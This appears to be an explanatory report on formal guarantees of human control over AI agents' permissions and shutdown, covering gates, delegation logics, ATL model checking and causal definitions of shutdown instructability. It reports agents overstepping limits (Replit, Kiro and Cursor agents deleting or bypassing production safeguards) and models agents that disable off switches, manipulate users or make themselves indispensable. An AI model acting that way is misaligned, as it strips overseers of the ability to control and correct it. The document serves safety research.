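# Formal guarantees of human control over an AI system's permissions and shutdown

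## What it means to control a setting of an AI system

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that uses other software on someone's behalf, for example to run database queries, edit files, buy cloud capacity or send mail. Organisations that deploy agents usually want to keep control of certain settings, above all whether the agent runs and what it is allowed to access. A formal guarantee of human control is a proof that humans keep control of those settings, under stated assumptions. The subject draws on computer security, which has worked on permissions for half a century, and on newer AI safety research about systems that might resist shutdown.

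A *control variable* is a setting of a deployed AI system that someone can change. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its online shop's order system. ("Agent" here always means the AI system.) The agent has four control variables, and three people at the company have some say over them: an operator, a security officer and a user who gives the agent its daily tasks.

| Variable | What it settles | Values | Who may change it |
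|---|---|---|---|
| r | whether the agent runs | 0 or 1 | the operator; the security officer and the user may only set it to 0 |
| w | whether the agent may write to the production database, the live one with real orders in it | 0 or 1 | the operator; the security officer may only set it to 0 |
| b | how much the agent may spend in a day | an amount in dollars | the operator; the user may only lower it |
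| s | whether the agent may start sub-agents, further agents that work for it | 0 or 1 | the operator; the security officer may only set it to 0 |

On an ordinary day, (r, w, b, s) = (1, 0, 200, 0). The agent runs, reads the production database without writing to it, spends at most 200 dollars and works alone.

The *operator* is the human or organisation entitled to set the control variables. A *party* is anyone or anything, including a machine, that can set one. If the agent finds a way to raise its own spending limit, it is a party regardless of what is in the table.

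Real deployments have similar variables. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that operates instruments in an automated laboratory, with a budget of sample injections and a one-time human approval for each campaign of experiments. A person can switch off the agent's permission to start runs on its own, and the change takes effect before its next action that alters anything. The agent also has a Stop control, which needs a description of what it stops and when, because it cancels the agent's current turn but does not interrupt an injection that the instrument is already handling.

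### Three meanings of "the operator controls w"

Saying that the operator controls w could mean that the operator has the right to set w. It could also mean that the operator can set w and keep it set, whatever the agent does. Or it could mean that the operator is likely to set w well, switching it off when writing would do damage. People tend to confuse these meanings, but one can easily be true without the others.

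Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 documented failures of deployed AI systems from two public incident repositories. The repositories collect mostly what reached the press, so the cases show that a failure happens but are weak evidence of how often. Several of them involve some form of w. In July 2025 a company founder placed Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze on code and actions, and the agent deleted the production database anyway. The freeze reached the agent through the same channel as its other instructions and carried no more weight than they did. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition of this kind as a request. The founder therefore had the right to set w to 0 but no way to make the agent comply.

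In another of their cases, an agent had the ability to act without the right to do so. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug. This access let it bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally needed. It tried to delete and rebuild an environment, which took down an AWS service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. In the shop's terms, the agent could set its own w to 1, though nobody had entitled it to. Software designers tend to overlook this difference between ability and right. According to *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, computational systems that encode norms generally equate having permission to do something with having the power to do it.

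A person can also have good judgement without control. A database engineer at the shop might see at a glance that the agent's next query will wipe the order table, but have no access to w and no authority over it. The reverse is probably more common, where an operator has a perfectly reliable switch but leaves it in the wrong position. In another of the 695 incidents, a Cursor coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, which is too little time for anyone to make a useful decision.

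John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), held that a person can override a system only with enough time, knowledge and skill. He wanted the knowledge to come from somewhere other than the system, since otherwise the person may just click "OK" on whatever appears. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a stricter definition, under which the overseer must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Each of these four conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the available interventions and their consequences. Causal power is close to ability in the sense used here, and the other conditions affect whether the person will set w well.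 The definition omits the right to set w, presumably because it applies to someone who already has the job.

Proofs apply most directly to ability, which can be defined fairly exactly. A party is able to set w to 0 if, once it has done so, no write by the agent reaches the production database, whatever the agent does. The last clause is needed because a cooperative agent would stop writing even if the setting were only a request. The right to set w is an input to the proof, and the company has to write it down first. Proofs mostly don't cover judgement, so a company can prove everything about its switch and still have a tired person operating it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about the opposite case, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and the organisation has an illusion of control.

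### What a guarantee consists of

A *guarantee* is a statement, backed by a proof or an exhaustive check, that a property holds in every case allowed by a stated model and stated assumptions. Tests alone do not establish a guarantee because they cover only the cases that someone tried.

A guarantee for w can be very short. Suppose a piece of software sits between the agent and the database and passes or refuses each request (security engineers would call it a gate). Let a(t) be the agent's request at step t, w(t) the value of w at that step, and e(t) what the database actually executes. The model is one rule:

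- if w(t) = 1, or if a(t) is not a write, then e(t) = a(t);
- otherwise e(t) = nothing.

We want to prove that whenever w(t) = 0, e(t) is not a write. There are two cases when w(t) = 0. If a(t) is not a write, the gate passes it unchanged, so e(t) is not a write either. If a(t) is a write, the database executes nothing. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose a(t), so it holds whether the agent is confused or highly intelligent and hostile.

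Nearly all the difficulty sits in the assumptions:

- Every write that the agent can cause goes through the gate. At PocketOS this would have been false: the agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing domains and that silently carried destructive authority over production.
- Only entitled parties can change w. An inherited credential like the one in the Kiro case breaks this.
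- The gate recognises a write when it meets one, including a "report" that alters a table as a side effect.
- The gate's code and the database behave as the rule describes, with an up-to-date value of w.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) gave a proof of this type for actual software, a minimalist agent framework named PocketFlow. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the AI model as a procedure with an empty body. The checker can use only the type of value that the procedure returns, so it has to establish the property for every action of that type. The theorem therefore covers every sequence of actions that an AI model could emit through the framework's interface. It depends on a condition they call effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through that interface. This is the first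 assumption in the list above, and both their proof and the small one here have to take it as given.

Other papers use different names for the four parts of a guarantee (model, property, assumptions, proof). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the result holds relative to the world model. That framework also allows probabilistic bounds, which count as guarantees in the sense used here only if the bound itself is the property proved. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

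The *trusted base* of a guarantee is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for it to hold. The guarantee remains true even if everything else malfunctions or is compromised by an attacker. A component is called trusted because the guarantee depends on it, which is no evidence that it deserves trust. For w, the trusted base includes the gate, the database server, whatever stores the passwords, and every administrator who could give the agent a new password. Moon and Varshney list the trusted base of their own proof. It contains the policy they verified against, the relations that tie their abstract model to the running code, the effect boundary, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. It does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts.

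### Two routes to the same setting

The shop could try to secure w = 0 in two ways. It could use an agent that defers, meaning that when the agent learns that w is 0, it does not write or look for a workaround. Researchers call the general disposition to accept correction and shutdown *corrigibility*. The shop could instead enforce w outside the agent, as the gate does, so that the agent's disposition makes no difference.

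The routes differ most in their trusted bases. On the first route, the base includes the agent's learned behaviour, which nobody can formally verify at present. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which deliberately planted bad behaviour survived standard safety training, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* stated in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. On the second route, the base excludes the agent but includes a good deal of ordinary software. Such software has bugs, but engineers know how to specify it, test it and sometimes prove it correct.

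For a setting like w, the second route looks clearly better, and practical guidance supports it. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, recommends that, where feasible, enforcing consequential prohibitions should not depend on how the agent interprets them. Current products and prototypes fall short of a proof, though. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforce them deterministically, either with conventional code or by asking the user. None comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct, although two include a formal analysis of the architecture. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, which mostly relied on frequent approval prompts or review by another AI model. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent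 mode, so a user there had no setting corresponding to w.

The first route is still useful because a gate checks only actions. It cannot stop an agent from gaining permissions by deceiving the operator, which an honest agent would not do. Suppose the agent falsely tells the operator that a repair is urgent and needs write access, and the operator believes it and sets w to 1. The gate works and every assumption behind the proof still holds, but the agent has gained write access through deception. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats permissions as clear and easily assessed points of intervention, but it advises organisations to plan for the possibility that highly capable systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of them. Moon and Varshney put truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their method.

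### Control, oversight and getting what one wants

The value of a guarantee about w also depends on the difference between control and oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as operational activity that acts in advance or in real time, and oversight as activity that belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event. The shop's operator exercises control by setting w to 0 before the agent starts work. A monthly review of the agent's query log is oversight. An alarm that flags odd queries is also oversight, and it prevents nothing until someone responds by changing a setting. The paper concludes that all preventive oversight depends on control.

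The line can blur, as in Gaube and colleagues' example of a factory with a human quality inspector, which can be described as a machine plus an overseer or as a single system that includes a human. They also use "oversight" more broadly, counting the intervention itself as part of it. The narrower usage is more useful for proofs because it singles out the step that has to work. It also includes the helpful condition that control requires either limits that someone has defined beforehand or a human who judges on the spot. The variables w and b are limits defined beforehand.

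*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway and to achieve them reliably. The party in control needs the capacity to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, a wide enough range of responses to cope with disturbances, and subordinate goals that broadly support one another. It need not hold a switch over anything in particular. On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements through which they get things done.

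In the shop example, the goal is that customers receive what they ordered. All four variables can be under perfect control and the shop can still fail to meet this goal. With w at 0, the agent can still produce wrong stock figures, which staff will use to reorder. It can waste exactly 200 dollars every day. The operator can set r to 0 at any moment, but may then discover that nobody left at the company knows how to run the order system by hand. Conversely, with good backups and a quick restore, the shop might keep its customers happy through a month when effectively nobody controlled w. Chin and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not require humans to have control over AI systems.

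Control of a few variables is narrower than control of outcomes, and neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It is also far easier to specify. A machine can record both the writes and the value of w, so a single logged write while w = 0 shows that the property "no write while w = 0" has failed. There is no such test for "customers receive what they ordered", which depends on suppliers, couriers and the weather, and on how many late parcels the company will tolerate. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, which is reasonable for a general theory, but a proof needs both words defined.

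A two-valued w is easy to specify but coarse. It cannot express "correct the stock levels but never delete a table", and Wang and colleagues found that users of real agents often lacked such an option between full delegation and shutdown. The shop could split w into a dozen finer permissions, each as easy to state as w, but the gate would have to distinguish corrections from deletions, and the operator would have a dozen settings to get right.

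## Stating in logic who can set which variable

A table listing who may change each of a dozen permissions is hard to reason about, and it doesn't show what happens when someone passes a permission on, or what two people can do together that neither can do alone. Logicians have built languages for such questions. Each formula in these languages has an exact truth condition, so a program can work out from a description of a system whether the formula holds in it, a process called model checking.

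### One owner per variable

The simplest suitable language is CL-PC, the coalition logic of propositional control, which Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge published in 2005. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) extended CL-PC with delegation to form DCL-PC. Papers in this field use "agent" for every participant, including humans. This report uses "party" instead.

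A model in CL-PC has two parts. The valuation says which variables are 1 and which are 0, and the control function gives each variable exactly one owner. For the shop, let O be the operator and A the agent. On an ordinary day r = 1, w = 0 and s = 0, and O owns all three. (The logic has only two-valued variables, so the spending limit b would have to become several of them.) Two definitions do most of the work:

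- can(i, φ) means that party i can make the statement φ true by choosing values for the variables it owns, while all other variables keep their values.
- controls(i, φ) means that both can(i, φ) and can(i, not φ) hold.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge write "can" as a diamond, and they also apply it to groups, whose members pool their variables. An agent i controls a statement if i can make it true and can also make it false. Requiring both excludes trivial cases. For example, everyone can bring it about that w is either 0 or 1, but nobody controls this because nobody can make it false. For a single variable p, controls(i, p) is true exactly when i owns p.

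A party's control over a compound statement can depend on the current values of variables it can't set. For example, a party that can set p but not q controls "p and q" as long as q is true.

The shop's table does not quite fit the logic, because the security officer may also set w to 0, which gives w more than one owner, and variables with several owners need a richer model. Someone also has to decide whether the control function records what each party is entitled to set or what it is able to set. A proof based on entitlements would have been correct but useless for the Kiro agent, because the agent could do more than anyone had entitled it to.

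### Delegating write access

Suppose the operator wants the agent to decide for itself when it needs to write, and hands over w. DCL-PC has an elementary step for this, in which O gives w to A. O can take this step only if it owns w. Afterwards A owns w, and nothing else changes. Since w is still 0, anyone who looks only at the settings sees no difference.

But the agent can now set w to 1, and the operator cannot set it back. Nor can the operator reclaim ownership, since only a variable's owner can transfer it. If the agent returns w straight after receiving it, every statement has the same truth value as at the start, by a theorem of DCL-PC, so the delegation is harmless. But nothing in the logic makes the agent return w. The agent could also pass w to a sub-agent, and then even a cooperative agent could not give it back.

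Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power to choose a variable's value first-order control, and the power to decide who holds that power second-order control. In DCL-PC, a variable's owner has both and loses both by giving the variable away. They note that human societies often separate the two, as when people let someone decide on their behalf but don't let that person hand the decision to a third. They sketch a variant with a second, fixed assignment that records who may transfer each variable. If O gives the agent w but keeps the right to transfer it, the agent can set w but cannot pass it on, and O can take w back at any time. They leave this variant to future work and prove nothing substantial about it.

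A revocable permission is also possible in the original logic, with two variables instead of one. (This construction is an illustration for the shop and does not come from the DCL-PC papers.) Let the operator own a grant g and the agent own a use u, and define

w = g and u.

Write access is then on when the operator grants it and the agent has activated it. Two facts hold whatever the current values are:

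- O can set g to 0, after which A cannot make w true. In symbols, can(O, not can(A, w)).
- O cannot choose g so that A is unable to make w false, because A can always set u to 0. In symbols, not can(O, not can(A, not w)).

The operator can forbid writing but cannot compel it. The agent can also keep w at 0 on its own, but it needs the operator to get w to 1. Under the definition of "controls", controls(O, w) is true when u = 1 and false when u = 0. The operator's power to forbid writing does not depend on the value of u, so it is the more useful property to prove.

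Withdrawal works without the agent's cooperation because the operator never transferred g. Under an axiom of DCL-PC, a party keeps ownership of a variable through every transfer except its own transfer of that variable. The agent can therefore transfer u among any number of sub-agents, and the operator will still own g.

This construction suits write access and the run state, where the dangerous value is 1. It doesn't suit a setting that the operator must be able to force on, such as logging. The definition for such a setting should use "or" instead of "and", so that the operator can force it on but not off.

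### Strategies over time

CL-PC describes a single round of choices, but stopping an agent can take several steps, and the agent may act during them. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, covers this case. The definitions below follow *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008).

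The system has finitely many states. In each state, all parties choose their moves simultaneously, and a table gives the next state for each combination of moves. A strategy specifies a party's move after any history. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ means that H has a strategy that makes φ hold on every resulting path, whatever the other parties do. H must choose this strategy first, and because it works against every sequence of replies, an opponent cannot prevent φ even by knowing the strategy in advance.

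The statement φ can be about time. F φ means φ is true now or at some later point, G φ means it is true now and at every later point, and X φ means it is true at the next step. H can also be a group. The empty group ∅ has no choices to make, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means φ is true on every possible path.

Let H be the operator. Two formulas about shutdown look similar:

- *Able now*: ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. The operator can force shutdown, starting from the present state.
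- *Always able*: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. Whatever anyone does, including the operator, the operator remains able to force shutdown.

A three-state system is enough to separate them. In the "guarded" state, the off switch works. In the "unguarded" state, the agent has disabled it, perhaps by moving its process to a machine the operator cannot reach.

| State | Operator's move | Agent's move | Next state |
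|---|---|---|---|
| guarded | press | work or grab | off |
| guarded | wait | work | guarded |
| guarded | wait | grab | unguarded |
| unguarded | press or wait | work or grab | unguarded |
| off | any | any | off |

A model checker finds the states where *able now* holds by working backwards from the set {off}. In each round it adds every state from which the operator has a move that leads into the set, whatever the agent does. The first round adds "guarded", because pressing leads to "off" whichever move the agent makes. The second round adds nothing, because no move leads out of "unguarded". So *able now* holds in "guarded" and "off".

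For *always able*, the checker starts from those two states and removes any state from which some combination of moves leads outside the set. It removes "guarded", because the operator may wait while the agent grabs, and only "off" is left. In the starting state, therefore, *able now* is true and *always able* is false. A company that successfully tests its off switch on the first day has evidence only for *able now*.

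*Always able* is arguably too strong, since the operator's own idleness can make it false. A weaker requirement is that the operator has some strategy for keeping the ability, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. This holds in "guarded", but only because the operator can press at once, after which the agent stays off. If the operator also wants the agent to keep running, no strategy works, because every step of waiting gives the agent a chance to grab. Adding a third move, "watch", that blocks a grab would give the operator such a strategy, but the operator would have to watch at every step, and *always able* would still be false.

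The other repair is to take "grab" away from the agent. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators for this. The resulting logic, ATL-D, can express that φ would hold after certain parties gained or lost a given action in all states of a given kind. If A loses "grab" in "guarded", *always able* becomes true there. In the paper's example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient. Granting one robot a new move and removing a move from the other ensures that the tank reaches the patient before it can go anywhere warm. ATL-D requires each party to keep at least one action in every state, so a removal that would take a party's last action has no effect. A modeller who wants an agent to be able to do nothing therefore has to include "do nothing" as an action.

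The table of moves also includes the rule that the press wins if the operator presses and the agent grabs in the same step. With the opposite rule, even *able now* would fail in "guarded".

An ATL guarantee also requires a strategy that is certain to succeed. Laroussinie and colleagues show a small system in which one party cannot enforce an outcome at the next step and the other cannot prevent it. An off switch could behave this way if it had two channels and the agent could block one of them at each step. Neither the operator nor the agent would have a strategy that is certain to work. An operator who picked a channel at random each time would almost surely succeed eventually, but ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off would still be false.

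### Deadlines

The F in these formulas sets no deadline. "Eventually off" is true of a run in which the agent stops after a thousand years. It is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record can show that it has failed, because shutdown might still come at the next step. "Off within k steps" is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. Here the bad thing is k steps passing without shutdown, which a record of k steps can show. An operator therefore needs a deadline to tell from the logs whether shutdown works. The k counts steps of the model, and converting it to seconds requires further assumptions about timing.

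The backward calculation also gives a deadline without further computation. If a state enters the set in round k, the operator can force shutdown from that state within k steps. In a system with n states, one of them "off", at most n − 1 rounds can add new states. So if the operator sees the whole state and can force shutdown at all, it can do so within n − 1 steps.

*Always able* contains an F, but it also reduces to a safety property once the model is fixed. In the example, it means that the system never enters the state "unguarded", which a single log entry can refute. The monitor has to record the states themselves and distinguish "guarded" from "unguarded". A log of button presses is not enough, because a year without any presses is compatible with both a working switch and a broken one.

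### The cost of checking

If every party sees the whole state, the time needed to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. Laroussinie and colleagues also recall that memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state, are enough in this setting.

ATL checking is difficult because a system can have so many transitions. Ten parties with two moves each have 1,024 combinations of moves in every state, and 30 two-valued settings give about a billion states. Engineers write a short description in terms of the settings instead of listing every state, so running time should be measured against the length of that description. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, report that ATL checking is EXP-complete by this measure. Every algorithm therefore takes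 exponential time on some inputs, though a regular system can be much easier to check.

Model checking for DCL-PC is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Van der Hoek and colleagues stated this correctly, but their proof had a gap. Their algorithm guesses and then negates the result, which turns "some guess succeeds" into "every guess fails", so their argument established only an exponential time bound. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) identifies the gap and gives an algorithm that stays within the memory bound. It also withdraws a theorem from earlier work by Balbiani and others, after a model checker gave the wrong answer on a tiny test case. Work by He and colleagues also corrects a published result about partly visible systems. A hand-written proof about an off switch could contain the same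 sort of mistake.

### An operator who sees only part of the state

So far the operator has known which state the system is in. Now suppose the agent runs on one of two servers, and the operator cannot tell which. The operator can send a kill command to server 1 or server 2. If the agent is on the chosen server, the command turns it off. Otherwise the command alerts the agent, and the operator can no longer turn it off.

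An operator wants to shut down an agent that is running on either server 1 or server 2, but does not know which. If the agent is on server 1, killing the process there succeeds. If it is on server 2, a different strategy succeeds. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) describes the two standard readings of ability in this situation. Objective ability requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, while subjective ability requires one strategy that succeeds from every state the party considers possible. Under both readings, the party must act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. The operator in this example has objective ability but lacks subjective ability, which is the only kind useful for operating a kill switch.

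The reading also affects how much computation is needed. The table gives He and colleagues' results for strategies without memory and adds the case of full sight for comparison. Δ₂P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers from a solver for NP problems, such as logical satisfiability. P^NEXP is similar, but its solver handles exponentially harder problems.

| Question | States listed one by one | Short description |
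|---|---|---|
| ATL, operator sees everything | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| ATL, operator sees part, either reading | Δ₂P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| One step ahead, objective ability | P | PSPACE |
| One step ahead, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂P | P^NEXP-complete |

As the last two rows show, even determining whether the operator can shut the agent down in the next step becomes much harder when the operator must also know how to do it. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that the problem is hard in practice as well as in theory, partly because the simple round-by-round calculation no longer works.

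Memory matters here, as it did not before. If the example is changed so that the agent stays on its server and a wrong kill command is harmless, but the operator gets no feedback, a strategy without memory sends the same command forever and may never succeed. An operator who remembers having tried server 1 is certain to succeed within two steps. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that ATL checking remains Δ₂P-complete when memory has a fixed bound. Without a bound, and with at least three parties, the problem is undecidable even if each strategy may use only finite memory, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

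The same is true if parties remember everything they have seen. Researchers had repeated this claim for years based on unpublished work, until Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They take an arbitrary computer program, written as a Turing machine, and build a game in which parties 1 and 2 try to avoid an error state while party 3 chooses among branches. Different branches represent different cells of the machine's memory. Party 1 cannot tell certain neighbouring branches apart, and party 2 cannot tell certain others apart, so each must act the same way in branches it cannot distinguish. This forces them to carry information from cell to cell exactly as the machine would. They can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether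 a machine halts.

The construction needs two allies who each see something the other doesn't, as could happen with an operator and a security officer who watch different dashboards. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, showed that the question becomes decidable again when observations are hierarchical, meaning that the parties can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. For the shop, that would mean letting the security officer see everything the operator sees. A single operator meets the condition trivially.

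*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) proposes computing bounds to avoid the full calculation. One bound comes from assuming that the operator sees everything. If even that operator could not force shutdown, the real one cannot either. This check can expose a bad design, but passing it does not guarantee that the real operator can force shutdown. The two-server example passes because an operator who could see the right server would always succeed.

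For a guarantee, it is probably better to fix the strategy in advance. If the procedure is "press stop, whatever the screen shows", the checker doesn't have to search for a strategy, and the operator doesn't have to tell any states apart. The checker only has to confirm that pressing leads to "off" on every path from every state that the operator considers possible. This can be expressed in CTL, an older and simpler logic that describes paths but not strategies. Checking takes polynomial time when the states are listed, and Balbiani and colleagues note that it stays within PSPACE for descriptions written for NuSMV, an established model checker. In the two-server example, the company would have to add one command that kills the process on both servers at once.

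## Defining control of shutdown through cause and effect

An operator who can force shutdown may still never request it, perhaps because the agent has hidden its mistakes. ATL is poorly suited to this case because its formulas describe only what the operator could do, not what the operator will do. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) instead uses a causal model in which the agent's behaviour influences the human's request, and the request influences whether the agent stops. A theorem based on this model therefore includes an assumption about the human's judgement.

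### The shutdown problem

A shutdown problem has at least five variables, each of which can influence the next:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is the agent's first decision, which it makes before the human requests anything.
- H is the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down.
- D₂ is the agent's second decision, typically whether to comply.
- S records whether the agent and all its sub-agents have shut down. S = 0 means that they have.
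- U is the human's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the human. Zero is neutral.

Because D₂ is separate from S, the model can represent an agent that tries to stop but can't, for example because it started sub-agents at D₁ that ignore it. The model also allows H to affect S directly, as when someone unplugs the system and D₂ makes no difference. It therefore covers both agents that defer to humans and shutdown enforced from outside.

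A policy fixes what the agent does at D₁ and D₂, given what it observes. Once the policy is fixed, the model gives a probability for every outcome, both normally and under interventions, which are written with "do". The intervention do(H = 0) sets the request to "shut down" regardless of what the human would have asked for, and leaves every other mechanism in the model unchanged.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly competent chatbot that aims to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The conversation benefits half of its users (L = 1) and harms the other half (L = 0). At D₁ the chatbot either manipulates the user (m = 1) or doesn't (m = 0). Users request what is good for them (h = l) unless they are manipulated, which flips the request. At D₂ the chatbot chooses whether to stop, and S always matches that choice. The utility is u = s(2l − 1), so continuing the conversation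 is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to a user who is harmed, while shutdown is worth 0 to both.

| Manipulates? | Response to the request | Utility if L = 1 | Utility if L = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| no | does the opposite | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| no | never stops | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| yes | obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| yes | does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The paper calls the policy that neither manipulates nor disobeys "respect-obey", and the policy that does both "manipulate-invert". The other rows follow from the same formulas. A policy is *beneficial* if its expected utility is at least 0.

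### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let I be the information that the human has when making the request. Let U₀ be the utility that the human would get if something forced the agent to shut down in otherwise identical circumstances. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever a shutdown request arrives, the agent and its sub-agents shut down.
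- *Vigilance*: with probability one, H = 0 if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I]. The human requests shutdown whenever, given that information, letting the agent go on has a lower expected utility than shutdown.
- *Caution*: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does not leave the human worse off than neutral, on average.

An agent can meet any two of these conditions and still do harm. The chatbot that doesn't manipulate its users but does the opposite of what they ask lacks only obedience. Its users request the right thing, and losing the chatbot would not harm them, yet their average outcome is −1/2. For the chatbot that never stops, the average outcome is 0 only because its users are evenly split between those it benefits and those it harms. If 40% of them benefited, the average would be −0.2.

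The "do" in the obedience condition means that the agent must stop even if the request is sent when nobody would otherwise have sent it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which requires only that the agent never keeps running after a request that is actually made. A chatbot that talked every user out of asking it to stop would satisfy the weaker version without ever having to stop. An operator can look for violations of the weaker version in ordinary logs, but checking the stronger one takes drills in which someone sends the request when nobody wants the agent to stop.

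The chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them fails only the vigilance condition, yet its users' average utility is −1/2. The expectations in this condition depend on the agent's actual policy, whatever the human believes about it, so a deceived user who sees no reason to stop a harmful agent is not vigilant. A vigilant user may also ask for shutdown far too often, since always asking satisfies the condition. Because the condition describes the agent and the human together, the same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with one user and not with another.

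Caution always holds in the chatbot example because shutdown is always worth 0. But suppose the shop's agent has dismantled the procedure staff used for taking orders by hand. The shop would now lose 10 units of utility if the agent were stopped and 3 if it continued. A well-informed operator has no reason to request shutdown, and the agent would stop at once if asked. Obedience and vigilance therefore both hold, but caution fails, and the shop loses 3 units because the agent has made itself indispensable.

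These conditions are a variant of corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues defined informally in 2015. Their corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction, doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps shutdown possible even when it creates new agents. Carey and Everitt's definition covers much of this but leaves room for some manipulation. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. The net effect is positive, so a vigilant human need not request shutdown. Their definition also refers only to behaviour, whereas "attempt" in the 2015 definition refers to intentions. This makes their definition easier to test, because the tester needs no access to the agent's internals.

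### What the conditions guarantee

The central result is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof divides the information the human might have into two groups. In the first group, shutdown has the higher expected utility. Vigilance ensures that the human requests it and obedience ensures that it happens, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. In the second group, the agent's policy does at least as well as shutdown by definition. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and E[U₀] ≥ 0 by caution. This averaging is valid because the human's information comes before S, so forcing a shutdown does not change how likely each piece of information is.

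Only the final step requires caution. Without caution, the human still does at least as well as under shutdown, but a shop that would lose 10 by stopping could still lose as much as 10.

Vigilance requires constant supervision, but an agent could in principle shut down at the right times without it. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if the agent shuts down with probability one whenever E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], whatever the human requests. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial by the same proof, except that shutdown in the first group now follows from the definition rather than from vigilance and obedience together.

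Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. The manipulate-invert chatbot manipulates users into making the opposite request and then does the opposite of what they ask, so it ends exactly the conversations that do harm. Users fare the same as they do with respect-obey, with an average of 1/2 for both. The chatbot even satisfies vigilance, because harmful conversations end without a request and users never need to make one. But it fails obedience because it continues when asked to stop.

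Alignment implies obedience under some conditions. The agent must be cautious, must not shut down in every case, and must have a decision that settles whether shutdown happens. It must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that, after a request, it can't rule out that shutdown is better. If such an agent kept running after a request, it would sometimes be running when it should have stopped, so it would not be aligned. This result guarantees only the weaker form of obedience, which covers requests that actually occur. It doesn't apply to the manipulate-invert chatbot, because that chatbot knows how it has distorted the request and can work out the user's interests exactly.

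### Changes of mind

The difference between the two chatbots appears when the user's wishes change. In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed *non-obstruction* as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt made both ideas precise. They hold the agent's policy fixed and consider a set of possible changes in the human's utility, each with a matching change in what the human requests. The policy is non-obstructive if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] still holds after each change.

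By their theorem, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. This last condition excludes some realistic cases. A user who enjoys the chatbot has no reason to request shutdown and so automatically counts as vigilant. If that user comes to dislike the chatbot but pays too little attention to request shutdown, the user is no longer vigilant, so the theorem doesn't cover the change.

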